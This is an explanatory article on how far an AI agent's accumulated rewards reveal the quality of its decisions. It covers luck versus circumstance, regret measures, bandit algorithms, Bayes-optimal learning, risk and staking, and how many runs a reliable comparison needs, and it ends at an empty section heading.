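# What an AI agent's accumulated rewards show about how it decides

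## What an agent's payoff record contains

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of the field in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent also receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Its goal is to maximize the sum of these rewards, which can be points in a video game or dollars in a trading account. Because the sum is easy to read and compare, people tend to rank agents by it, assuming that the agent with the larger sum decides better.

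An agent that accumulates more reward has often made better decisions, but it may also have been lucky or worked in an environment where rewards were easier to get. Telling these explanations apart is mostly a matter of experimental design and statistics. One part of the problem is philosophical, because decision theorists disagree about whether high rewards show anything about rationality when someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs according to that prediction.

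### Policies, procedures and slot machines

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, set out the standard definitions. A policy gives, for each situation the agent may be in, the probability of each action. A run is one complete episode of an agent in an environment, and its return is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about nine-tenths of its face value. With γ = 1, which is safe only if the run ends, the return is the plain total. The expected return is the average over very many runs of the same policy in the same environment. A payoff record contains returns; the expected return is something an observer has to estimate from them.

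An agent's decision procedure is the method by which it turns its information into choices. The procedure produces both the agent's individual acts and the policy it settles on. Two procedures can settle on the same policy. For example, one agent might try every option fifty times and then stick with the best, while another weighs all its past results before each choice. After a while both may be doing exactly the same thing, and their later records would look alike, but the agents would behave differently again as soon as the payoffs changed.

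A procedure has a flaw if some feature of it is one that an available alternative, with the same information and the same goal, would improve on. The conditions matter. A method that needs tomorrow's stock prices is not available today, and a cautious agent that aims to avoid ruin is not flawed for earning less than a reckless one. (Which circumstances to hold fixed in the comparison is itself in dispute once a predictor is involved.)

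The simplest setting for studying this is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose payoff rates it does not know. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) stresses that the problem is hard because the agent sees only the payoff of the arm it pulled, not what the other arms would have paid. The agent therefore has to use some pulls to learn about the arms. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the study of such problems back to 1933. Performance is usually measured by regret, which *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) defines as the shortfall in expected total reward compared with always pulling the best arm.

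### Good outcomes and good decisions

Pan and Schölkopf begin with two people who buy lottery tickets and pick their favourite numbers. One of them wins a million dollars. In a fair lottery both choices had the same expected reward, so winning isn't evidence of a better pick. It also doesn't show that buying a ticket was sensible. If a ticket costs two dollars and returns one dollar on average, anyone who only wants money, including the winner, makes a better decision by keeping the two dollars.

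A learning agent's return can also hide a bad choice. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a 100-step test environment in which the agent's first choice selects one of two branches. On the first branch, the agent's last action determines the reward, which is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. On the second, a coin toss near the start determines the reward, regardless of what the agent does afterwards. Apart from some added noise, winning the toss gives the same return as perfect play on the first branch. Choosing the coin toss therefore halves the expected return compared with perfect play, but in half of the runs where the agent makes this mistake, the return doesn't reveal it.

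People find this hard to keep in mind when they judge others. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the mean difference was 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

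Baron and Hershey accept that an evaluator who knows less than the decision maker did can treat the outcome as a clue to what the decision maker knew, which is why a crash is a fair reason to open an inquiry. The students may have been reasonable for the same reason, since a physician whose patient survives may have known something that the description left out. To rule out this explanation, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with money gambles, telling subjects that a fair roulette wheel settled every outcome and that the person choosing had no further relevant information. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3), so even payoffs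 he never received affected the ratings.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating of the decision was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap remained among the few dozen participants who said that outcomes should not count. However, the replication used a single scenario and had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

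An agent should still learn from its outcomes. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing cards from a deck is informative if you don't know how many of them are red, but not if the deck is an ordinary one and you put each card back. An agent facing a bandit problem is like someone drawing from the unknown deck. A pull that yields no reward is a reason to lower its estimate of that arm, but not a reason to think the pull was a mistake given what the agent knew beforehand.

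Current language-model agents sometimes choose a worse option because of one chance failure. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave eleven models a recurring task with two interchangeable tools and a log of at least 180 past runs of each, in which one tool was clearly more reliable. In a scripted earlier run, the better tool failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, as agents with a memory commonly do, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson alongside the full log and chose a tool. It chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the note in memory was about something irrelevant. Most of the effect arose when the log did not say that failures were independent, so a recent failure might reasonably have suggested a current fault. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the log said they were independent. Rates varied widely between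 models, from none for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max. The tasks were synthetic, the models only named a tool and never ran it, and the study has a single author. Still, it suggests that a long record can be hard to interpret, because early bad luck can change the agent's policy and therefore its later choices.

### Two machines

Luck is only one way for a record to mislead. Take two slot machines with two arms each, where every pull pays either 1 or 0. On the rich machine the arms pay with probability 0.6 and 0.5, on the poor machine with probability 0.5 and 0.3. Agent A plays the rich machine and takes the better arm 60% of the time. Agent B plays the poor one and takes the better arm 95% of the time. Over 1,000 pulls A expects

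1,000 × (0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 560

and B expects

1,000 × (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3) = 490.

If the totals come out at exactly these values, chance is a poor explanation for the gap of 70. Each of A's pulls yields a reward with an average probability of 0.56, so its variance is 0.56 × 0.44, or about 0.246. For B, the variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.250. Over 1,000 pulls per agent, the gap has a variance of about 496 and a standard deviation of about 22. If the agents had equal expected totals, a gap of at least 70 in either direction would occur roughly once in 600 comparisons. A judge who stopped here would conclude that A is the better decision maker.

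Yet B picks the better arm far more often. Swapping the machines, with each agent's share of better pulls held fixed, gives all four expected totals:

| | Rich machine (0.6 and 0.5) | Poor machine (0.5 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A (better arm 60% of the time) | 560 | 420 |
| B (better arm 95% of the time) | 595 | 490 |

B does better on each machine. The original comparison could hardly have shown this, because an agent that always pulled the worse arm of the rich machine would have an expected payoff of 500, the same as an agent that played the poor machine perfectly.

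The split of A's 70 extra points between the machine and the way A chooses depends on which is swapped first. If A moves to the poor machine first, its total falls from 560 to 420, so the machine accounts for 140 points. Replacing A with B then raises the total to 490, so A's procedure accounts for −70. If B instead replaces A on the rich machine first, the total rises from 560 to 595, so the procedure accounts for −35. Moving B to the poor machine then lowers the total to 490, so the machine accounts for 105. Both splits add up to 70, and neither order is better justified than the other.

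The discrepancy arises because the effect of an agent's procedure depends on its machine. B takes the better arm 35 percentage points more often than A does. A better pull is worth 0.1 more than a worse one on the rich machine and 0.2 more on the poor machine, so over 1,000 pulls B's advantage is 35 on the rich machine and 70 on the poor one. Averaging the two orders gives 122.5 for the machine and −52.5 for the procedure. This rule, known as the Shapley value, is a bookkeeping convention and adds no information about the agents. In this example, A's procedure lowered its total in either order. For an agent that suits one machine and not the other, the two orders could give effects with opposite signs.

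Holding the shares fixed is also a simplification, and it probably favours B. An agent that has to learn which arm is better needs about four times as many pulls to tell 0.6 from 0.5 as to tell 0.5 from 0.3 with the same confidence. Some of B's 95% may therefore be due to the poor machine, where the better arm is easier to spot. Testing this would require running both agents on both machines and counting again.

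### Luck and circumstance

Circumstance is whatever the agent finds in place and did not choose: its environment, starting state, rivals and opportunities. Luck is how chance events turned out within a given circumstance, compared with their average. A's getting the rich machine is therefore circumstance, although in everyday speech we would call it luck.

Separating luck from circumstance matters because luck becomes less important as the record grows, while circumstance does not. If both agents play 10,000 pulls instead of 1,000, the expected gap grows to 700, but its standard deviation grows only to about 70. The expected gap is then about ten standard deviations, up from about three. A judge who treats the machines as equivalent therefore grows more certain of the wrong answer as the record gets longer.

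Whether a reward reflects luck or circumstance depends on what one counts as a repetition. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a girl, Alice, who joins a football game among strangers and plays rather badly, but whose strong partner, Megan, scores the winning goal. A standard learning algorithm in Alice's place would credit her mistakes with the victory and reinforce them. The paper calls Alice lucky, which is right if she gets a new partner at random every week, because good and bad partners will even out. But if Megan is her partner every week, the advantage will never even out, and Megan is part of the circumstance. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, make the general point that luck depends on what one's model of the situation treats as random. A claim that an agent was lucky is therefore incomplete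 unless it specifies what stays fixed.

Before drawing any conclusion about A's procedure from its 560 points, a judge has to settle three questions. The first is what to compare the score with, since 560 looks good next to B's 490 but less good next to the 600 that A's own better arm would have yielded. The second is how much of the difference chance could have produced. The third is whether the circumstances were the same. With slot machines, the judge can make them the same by having both agents play one machine, but that may be impossible if somebody first predicts how each agent will choose and fills the machine accordingly.

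## Choosing what to compare the total with

A reader can learn little about an agent from a total of 560 points without another number to compare it with, and the choice of that number determines how much the agent's circumstances affect the comparison. Ranking agents by the raw total G leaves in the full effect of both circumstances and luck. That is enough for an investor who only wants to know the account balance, but not for someone judging how the agent decides.

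The most common alternative is a rival's total. If A and B worked in the same environment, the difference G(A) − G(B) removes whatever the environment gave to both, but the result still depends on how good the rival is. The economist Armen Alchian made this point about firms in 1950, as quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007). Profits go to firms that are better than their actual competitors, as in a race where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". An agent with serious flaws can therefore beat a weak rival, which is one reason some designers of business simulations use an expert's strategy as the rival.

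### Regret against fixed and changing arms

Regret replaces the rival with a strategy defined by the environment itself. In a bandit problem, let μₐ be the average payoff of arm a, μ* the highest of these averages, and Δₐ = μ* − μₐ the gap between them. If an agent pulls arm a Nₐ times in T pulls, then its expected regret, in the form that Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) give in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, is

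R(T) = T × μ* − E[G] = Σₐ Δₐ × E[Nₐ]

For every pull of a worse arm, the right-hand side adds the gap between the best arm's average reward and that arm's, whatever reward the pull gave. In the two-machine example, A's expected 560 points on the rich machine (arms averaging 0.6 and 0.5) give a regret of 40, and B's 490 on the poor machine (0.5 and 0.3) give a regret of 10. B therefore ranks above A by regret, although A has the higher total.

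Payoff rates can also change during a run. Write μₜ(a) for the rate of arm a at step t, and aₜ for the arm the agent pulls. External regret compares the agent with the best single arm for the whole run:

maxₐ Σₜ μₜ(a) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

Dynamic regret compares it with the best sequence of arms, which may switch at every step:

Σₜ maxₐ μₜ(a) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

If the two arms of the rich machine swap rates after 500 of 1,000 pulls, pulling either arm throughout earns an expected 550 points, and the best sequence earns an expected 600. An agent that never leaves its first arm has an external regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 50. One that follows the swap and pulls the better arm 90% of the time earns an expected 590 points, so its external regret is −40 and its dynamic regret is 10. External regret is too lenient here because it compares the agent with a strategy that also ignores the swap. Dynamic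 regret can be too harsh. If a coin toss decided at every step which arm was better, every agent would have an expected dynamic regret of 50, because it could only guess.

Both formulas use average payoffs because an agent can fall short of a strategy that knew every payoff in advance without making any mistakes. On the rich machine, that strategy would score whenever at least one arm was about to pay, which happens on 80% of pulls if the arms are independent. An agent that always pulled the better arm would score 200 points less. The formulas also assume that the agent's earlier actions don't affect later payoffs. When the environment does react to the agent, policy regret, discussed in a later section, is the better measure.

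### How regret depends on the machine

Regret corrects for how generous a machine is, but not for how hard it is to learn. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound that makes this precise. For two arms that pay either 1 or 0, where the worse arm pays at rate μ and the better one at μ*, the ratio R(T)/ln T is in the long run at least

Δ / kl(μ, μ*), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

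The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl, measures how quickly data from an arm with rate p rule out the rate q. The agent has to keep checking that the worse arm isn't the better one, and only pulls of that arm provide the evidence. After n of these pulls, the data are typically about exp(n × kl) times as likely under the true rate as under the alternative. A wrong conclusion could lose the agent an amount of reward proportional to T, so it needs this ratio to reach about T. That takes about ln T / kl pulls, each of which reduces the expected total reward by Δ.

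At 1,000 pulls, where ln T is 6.91, the leading terms are

rich machine: 0.1 / 0.0204 × 6.91 ≈ 34

poor machine: 0.2 / 0.0823 × 6.91 ≈ 17

The rich machine has the larger term because the agent needs about 338 pulls of the worse arm on that machine, compared with 84 on the poor one. Part of the gap between A's regret of 40 and B's regret of 10 may therefore come from the difference between the machines.

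The bound covers only consistent strategies, which *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as those whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Without this condition, an agent that always pulls the left arm would refute the bound on every machine where the left arm is better. The bound is also asymptotic, and *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) warns that it means little over a finite run when the arms are close. With rates of 0.50 and 0.51, the leading term at 1,000 pulls is 345, but an agent that pulled the worse arm every time would lose only 10 points.

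A simple procedure shows how far actual regret can be from the leading term. Slivkins analyses "explore-first", in which the agent tries each arm a set number of times and then stays with the one that has paid more. A normal approximation gives its expected regret over 1,000 pulls:

| | Rich machine | Poor machine |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-first, 20 tries per arm | 27 | 22 |
| Explore-first, 100 tries per arm | 16 | 20 |
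| Leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound | 34 | 17 |

The agent loses more on the rich machine when it tries each arm 20 times, but more on the poor one when it tries each arm 100 times. A judge therefore can't apply the same correction for difficulty to every agent.

Both versions also do better on the rich machine than the supposed lower bound. They aren't consistent, because the chance of settling on the wrong arm never shrinks after the trial period. In a longer run, this leads to large losses. Over 10,000 pulls of the rich machine, the version with 20 tries loses about 260 points, while the leading term grows only to 45.

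Good algorithms can stay below the leading term for a long time too. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, on a problem with six arms that give a reward between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Its regret grew almost linearly at first and reached the logarithmic bound only in extremely long runs. They distinguish an initial phase in which the agent pulls all arms about equally, a transition in which it begins to detect differences between them, and a final logarithmic phase that many applications never reach. In a short run, a large regret may only mean that the agent hasn't had time to learn.

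### The best policy given what the agent knew

Regret compares the agent's total with the total from choosing the best arm every time. A learner starts without the information needed to do this, so some regret is unavoidable and isn't by itself evidence of a flaw. A fairer comparison would be with a strategy that has only the agent's own information.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008) explain the difference in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. Let V(ν, π) be the long-term reward of policy π in environment ν. If the agent knows its environment, finding the best policy is purely a matter of computation. If it doesn't, it can give each possible environment a weight w(ν) and choose the policy with the highest weighted average

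V(ξ, π) = Σ w(ν) × V(ν, π)

where ξ stands for the weighted mixture. Such an agent is called Bayes-optimal. The shortfall of any other policy from this maximum is the closest formal counterpart to a flaw, because both policies start from the same information.

For bandit problems with independent arms and discounted rewards, a rule named after the statistician John Gittins gives the Bayes-optimal policy. As *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes it, the agent gives each arm an index by comparing it with a deterministic alternative, and always chooses the arm with the highest index. The index is roughly the guaranteed payment per step that the agent would find exactly as good as the arm. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) applies the rule to a choice between an unknown option and a sure payoff. The agent experiments with the unknown option as long as that option's index is above the sure payoff.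 Once it stops, it learns nothing more about the option, so it never goes back.

This means that an optimal agent can settle on the worse option for good. Suppose the sure option pays 0.5 per step. The unknown arm is equally likely to be good, paying 1 with probability 0.6, or dead, never paying anything. One success proves that the arm is good, and each failure multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.4. If q is the agent's current probability that the arm is good, then trying it once more, and keeping it only if it pays, is worth

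0.6q − 0.5 + 0.6q × 0.1γ/(1 − γ)

more than taking the sure payoff forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this is positive only when q is above 44%, so the agent gives up after a single failure. A good arm fails on its first pull 40% of the time, and in all those cases the agent takes the worse option forever. With γ = 0.99, it gives up after three failures and misses a good arm 6.4% of the time. With γ = 0.999, it gives up after six and misses one 0.4% of the time.

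*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) established this kind of incomplete learning for two arms, which are prices that a seller can charge. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that later work extended the result to more arms and other payoff distributions, but that the result depends on discounting. An agent that values the future as much as the present will eventually find the better arm. The discounting agent's regret grows by 0.1 per step without limit, but its shortfall from the best policy for its information and goal is zero.

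The weakness of this standard is that it depends on the agent's initial weights. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of these weights can make a Bayes-optimal agent follow almost any habit. This happens if the agent thinks it likely enough that departing from the habit would lead to zero reward forever. It then keeps to the habit as long as this brings some reward, and because it never departs, it never finds evidence against the belief. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. The agent is still optimal by its own weights. An evaluator must therefore decide whether to treat the initial beliefs as information the agent was given or as part of the procedure being evaluated, and the verdict can depend entirely on that decision.

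### Environments that do not forgive mistakes

A bad choice in a bandit problem wastes only one pull, but other environments contain traps that an agent can't leave. Suppose an agent's first action is a choice between two options. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't tell which is which. Each option is the wrong one in one of the two possible versions of this environment, so no procedure does well in both. An agent that ends such a run with no reward may have decided as well as any agent could.

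Ryabko and Hutter identify a class of environments, which they call value-stable, that a learner can be expected to master. An agent in such an environment may take k actions, possibly bad ones, before it finds out how the environment works. It can then still catch up with an agent that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss d(k) that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable collection of value-stable environments, a single policy reaches the best possible long-run average reward in every one.

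Being able to recover eventually is not enough for an agent to learn. In one of Ryabko and Hutter's examples, action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b may always give 0, or it may give 2, but only after the agent has chosen b more times in a row than it has ever chosen a. An agent that has chosen a for a million steps needs about a million steps without reward to test b. If it keeps running such tests and b always gives 0, its average reward repeatedly falls to a half or less. If it stops testing, it misses the higher reward forever in some environment in the collection. Value-stability is sufficient for learning but not necessary, since Ryabko and Hutter also give a collection without it that a single policy can still master.

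An agent that falls into a trap after ignoring a warning has decided badly, because the best policy given its information would have avoided the loss. An agent that had no warning ends with the same total, so a judge has to look at what each agent could see before it acted.

### Averaging over many environments

Because a single environment can be unfair to an agent, its total can be averaged over many, but the average is useful only if some environments get more weight than others. Suppose an agent gets a point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and every possible sequence of a given length has equal weight. Whatever the agent has seen so far, half of the sequences that match it continue with 0 and half with 1, so every agent averages half the points, whether it looks for patterns or always guesses 0. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. An agent can score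 above average only if the weights favour the kind of environment that suits it.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposes weights that favour simple environments. The score of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(ν, π)

where the sum covers all computable environments, V lies between 0 and 1, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces environment ν. Every additional bit halves the weight. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects, almost all environments need more than 100 bits, yet those that need 100 or fewer determine almost the entire score.

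The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing it can change how agents rank, although they found that the ranking of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices. Leike and Hutter later showed that the effect can be large. They take an agent with the highest possible score, note its first action, and choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, where that first action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to full reward forever. The top agent now scores close to 0, and others score close to 1. Also, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it a score as close to the top as one likes.

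Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural one. The problem also arises in ordinary test suites. Suppose the left arm is better on the rich machine and worse on the poor one. An agent that always pulls left has expected totals of 600 and 300 points, compared with 560 and 420 for A. It learns nothing, yet it beats A if the rich machine gets more than three-quarters of the weight. B has a higher expected total than A on both machines, so no choice of weights can reverse that comparison. A result like B's is more informative, but it holds only for the environments tested. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments no policy is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for every policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its competitor.

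### Whether money is the goal

All the comparisons so far treat 200 points as exactly twice as good as 100. People often don't want money to be treated this way. Suppose an agent starts with one unit of money and can make 20 even-money bets in a row, each with a 60% chance of winning. It can stake 20% of its current wealth every time or all of it every time.

| After 20 bets | Stake 20% | Stake everything |
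|---|---|---|
| Mean wealth | 2.19 | 38.3 |
| Median wealth | 1.50 | 0 |
| Chance of losing everything | 0 | 99.996% |

Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per bet, while staking 20% multiplies it by 1.04. But the mean of 38.3 from staking everything comes entirely from the one case in about 27,000 in which the agent wins every bet and ends with more than a million units. An agent that stakes 20% can't lose everything, though it ends below its starting wealth about 40% of the time.

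The 20% stake follows from a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. For a stake f, this rate is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 0.2, where it is about 2% per bet. An agent whose goal is the highest expected total should stake everything, and this is the goal that a designer sets by using plain profit as the reward in reinforcement learning. An agent that should grow its wealth steadily should follow Kelly's rule.

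If enough agents stake everything, some of them will probably top a ranking by total wealth. Among 100,000 such agents, about four should be left at the end, each with more than a million units. An agent that stakes 20% can reach at most 38.3 units, by winning all 20 bets. Someone who looked only at the top of the ranking would conclude that agents get rich by staking everything.

### When markets favour accurate traders

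Milton Friedman and other economists justified models in which everyone behaves rationally by arguing that markets remove traders with poor judgement over long periods, because those traders lose their money to better ones. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked out when this argument holds. They found that in complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible future event, only beliefs and discount factors determine which traders survive, in the sense that their consumption doesn't shrink towards zero.

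For the case where the same chances apply independently in every period, Blume and Easley (2008) give a simple formula in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. Trader i has the survival index

s(i) = ln β(i) − Σ ρ ln(ρ/ρ(i))

where β(i) is the trader's discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible events, with true probability ρ and believed probability ρ(i). The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time measuring how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually vanishes.

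Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%. One trader knows this, and another believes it is 50%, which lowers the second trader's index by 0.020. If both have the same discount factor, the accurate trader ends up with all the wealth. But if the accurate trader's discount factor is 0.95 and the mistaken trader's is 0.98, the indices are −0.051 and −0.040, and the accurate trader's share of the wealth falls to zero, because the other trader's extra patience more than makes up for the wrong belief. If all traders are equally patient and all are wrong, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth.

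Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in this model. This is consistent with the betting example because the model assumes that the traders' total resources stay within fixed bounds and that each trader would give up a great deal to avoid being left with nothing, so no trader stakes everything.

In incomplete markets, where traders can't buy a claim on every event, accurate beliefs may not be enough for a trader to survive, even among equally patient traders. Blume and Easley describe a case in which some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and drive up its price. Traders with correct beliefs see that saving at such prices is a poor deal, so they save less and consume more now. This is their best available choice, but it eventually leads the optimists to displace them from the market.

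## Ruling out chance with repeated and paired runs

After choosing what to compare an agent's total reward with, an evaluator still has to ask whether chance could have produced the difference. More data helps, but how much a long run helps depends on whether early results affect what the agent does later.

If an agent always pulls the better arm of the rich machine, its rewards are independent. The average of n rewards has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward, so a run a hundred times as long gives an average ten times as precise. The same holds for agent A, which takes the better arm on 60% of its pulls regardless of what it has earned so far. The earlier estimate that chance would produce a 70-point gap between A and B only once in about 600 comparisons relied on this independence.

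A learning agent is different because its early results affect its later choices. On the rich machine, the explore-first procedure tries each arm 20 times, then settles on one for the rest of the run. It settles on the worse arm in about 26% of runs, so its total depends mainly on what happened in the first 40 pulls.

| Length of the run | Standard deviation of the total | The same, if pulls were independent |
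|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pulls | 45 | 16 |
| 10,000 pulls | 440 | 49 |
| 100,000 pulls | 4,400 | 156 |

At 10,000 pulls, a judge who treated the pulls as independent would underestimate the standard deviation by a factor of nine. The average reward per pull has a standard deviation of about 0.044 at every length in the table, so a longer run tells the judge almost nothing more about the procedure. Averaging over ten separate runs of 1,000 pulls would reduce that standard deviation to 0.014. But short runs only measure short-run performance, and a procedure that earns more than another over 1,000 pulls may earn less over 10,000.

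### Rare runs with very large losses

Explore-first commits to one arm by design. Better algorithms never stop trying the other arm, but they can still choose the best one only rarely for a very long time. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound, such as Thompson sampling. They prove that for many kinds of continuous rewards, including normally distributed ones, the probability of a regret above x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a fixed fraction of the run's length T. So a regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. If regret were normally distributed, very large regrets would be practically impossible.

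These runs go wrong when the best arm happens to give low rewards at the start. The agent then rarely pulls it and gets little evidence that could correct the mistake. The agent does correct the opposite error, overrating a worse arm, because it keeps pulling that arm and observing its rewards.

The probabilities are easy to work out for KL-UCB, another algorithm that matches the bound. At each step it estimates, for every arm, the highest payoff rate still compatible with the data, and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. The better arm of the rich machine fails on all of its first m pulls with probability 0.4^m. KL-UCB raises its estimate for an arm it isn't pulling only slowly, so the estimate takes about 2^m steps to get back above 0.5, the other arm's rate. Ten failures in a row occur in about one run in 9,500 and keep the agent away from the better arm for about 1,000 steps. Each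 further failure multiplies the probability by 0.4 and doubles the time away. The probability of staying away for more than x steps therefore falls as x^(−1.32), where 1.32 is ln 0.4 / ln 0.5.

Fan and Glynn prove that this is the correct exponent for arms that pay 1 or 0. The tail is lighter than 1/x but still heavy. On the poor machine the exponent is 1.94, so an absence ten times as long is about 88 times as rare there, compared with 21 times as rare on the rich machine. Fan and Glynn's simulations of KL-UCB, with payoff rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and 5,000 pulls, agree with the predicted exponent of 1.36. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to rewards that can take any finite number of values, and find that the upper and lower limits on the tail match exactly for a generalized version of KL-UCB.

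The tail gets heavier if the algorithm's assumptions are wrong. If rewards are normally distributed with twice the variance KL-UCB assumes, the probability that the agent spends most of the run on the worse arm falls only as 1/√T instead of 1/T. Expected regret then grows as a power of T, although the algorithm was designed to keep it logarithmic.

A judge who looks at only a few runs will probably see none of the bad ones, and will underestimate both the average regret and its spread. With a 1/x tail, average regret grows only as the logarithm of T, while the standard deviation of regret grows at least roughly as fast as √T. Fan and Glynn show that an agent can reduce the probability of a regret above x to about x^(−(1+b)) by exploring more by a factor of 1 + b, but this raises its average regret. Whether that is an improvement depends on the agent's goal, as it did for the agents that staked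 all their money.

Neural-network agents can fail in a similar way. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained the same agent 40 times on each of five simulated robot tasks. On some tasks, most of the variance came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. Ten runs on a walking task had an average score of 769 and a standard deviation of 350. They traced failures on that task to network outputs so large that the agent stopped learning from its errors. Across 21 tasks, several small changes to the algorithm together raised the average score and reduced the average standard deviation by more than a factor of three. The failures were partly bad luck, but a flaw in the original procedure made training vulnerable to it.

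### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each complete n independent runs, their returns have the same standard deviation σ, and their true averages differ by Δ. The difference between the two observed averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% significance level reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. If the agents are equally good, this happens in 5% of experiments. Power is the probability that the test detects a gap that does exist. For a power of 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold, which gives

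n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

For a gap of half a standard deviation, σ/Δ is 2, so n is 2 × 7.85 × 4 = 62.8, which rounds up to 63 runs per agent. If the gap is half as large, the judge needs four times as many runs.

The two explore-first agents from the previous section, with 100 and 20 tries per arm, differ by 11 points in expected regret over 1,000 pulls of the rich machine. Their totals have standard deviations of about 26 and 45, so a judge needs about 180 runs of each agent to detect the difference reliably. A judge who saw only one run of each would often rank them in the wrong order.

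Small experiments also exaggerate the gaps they detect. With ten runs per agent and a true gap of half a standard deviation, the power is only about 20%, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The observed gap has to be at least 0.88 standard deviations to count as significant, so anyone who reports only significant results from such experiments overstates the true gap by at least 75%.

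The formula assumes that the averages are approximately normal and that the judge knows σ. Both assumptions are doubtful for heavy-tailed regret, because a few rare runs determine most of σ. A pilot study of ten runs may include none of these rare runs, and the sample size calculated from it would then be much too small.

### Training runs and test episodes

A trained agent's score varies for two reasons. Another training run of the same procedure would have produced a different policy, and the same policy would have scored differently in other test episodes. Let τ² be the variance of the policies' true average scores across training runs, and σ² the variance of a single test episode around its policy's true average. If a judge trains n agents independently and tests each one in m episodes, the variance of the overall average is

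τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

More test episodes reduce only the second term. Suppose τ is 3 points and σ is 4. One training run with one test episode gives an average with a standard deviation of 5. Testing that agent 16 times reduces the standard deviation to 3.2, and further tests cannot bring it below 3. Sixteen training runs with one test each reduce it to 1.25. The sample-size formula still applies, with τ² + σ²/m in place of σ².

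Someone about to deploy one particular trained agent can ignore τ, because that agent's policy is already fixed. But τ matters when comparing the procedures that produced the agents, and it is often the larger of the two terms. Bjorck and colleagues evaluated each trained agent over ten episodes and found that the variance from using so few episodes was small compared with the variance between training runs.

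### How much language-model agents vary

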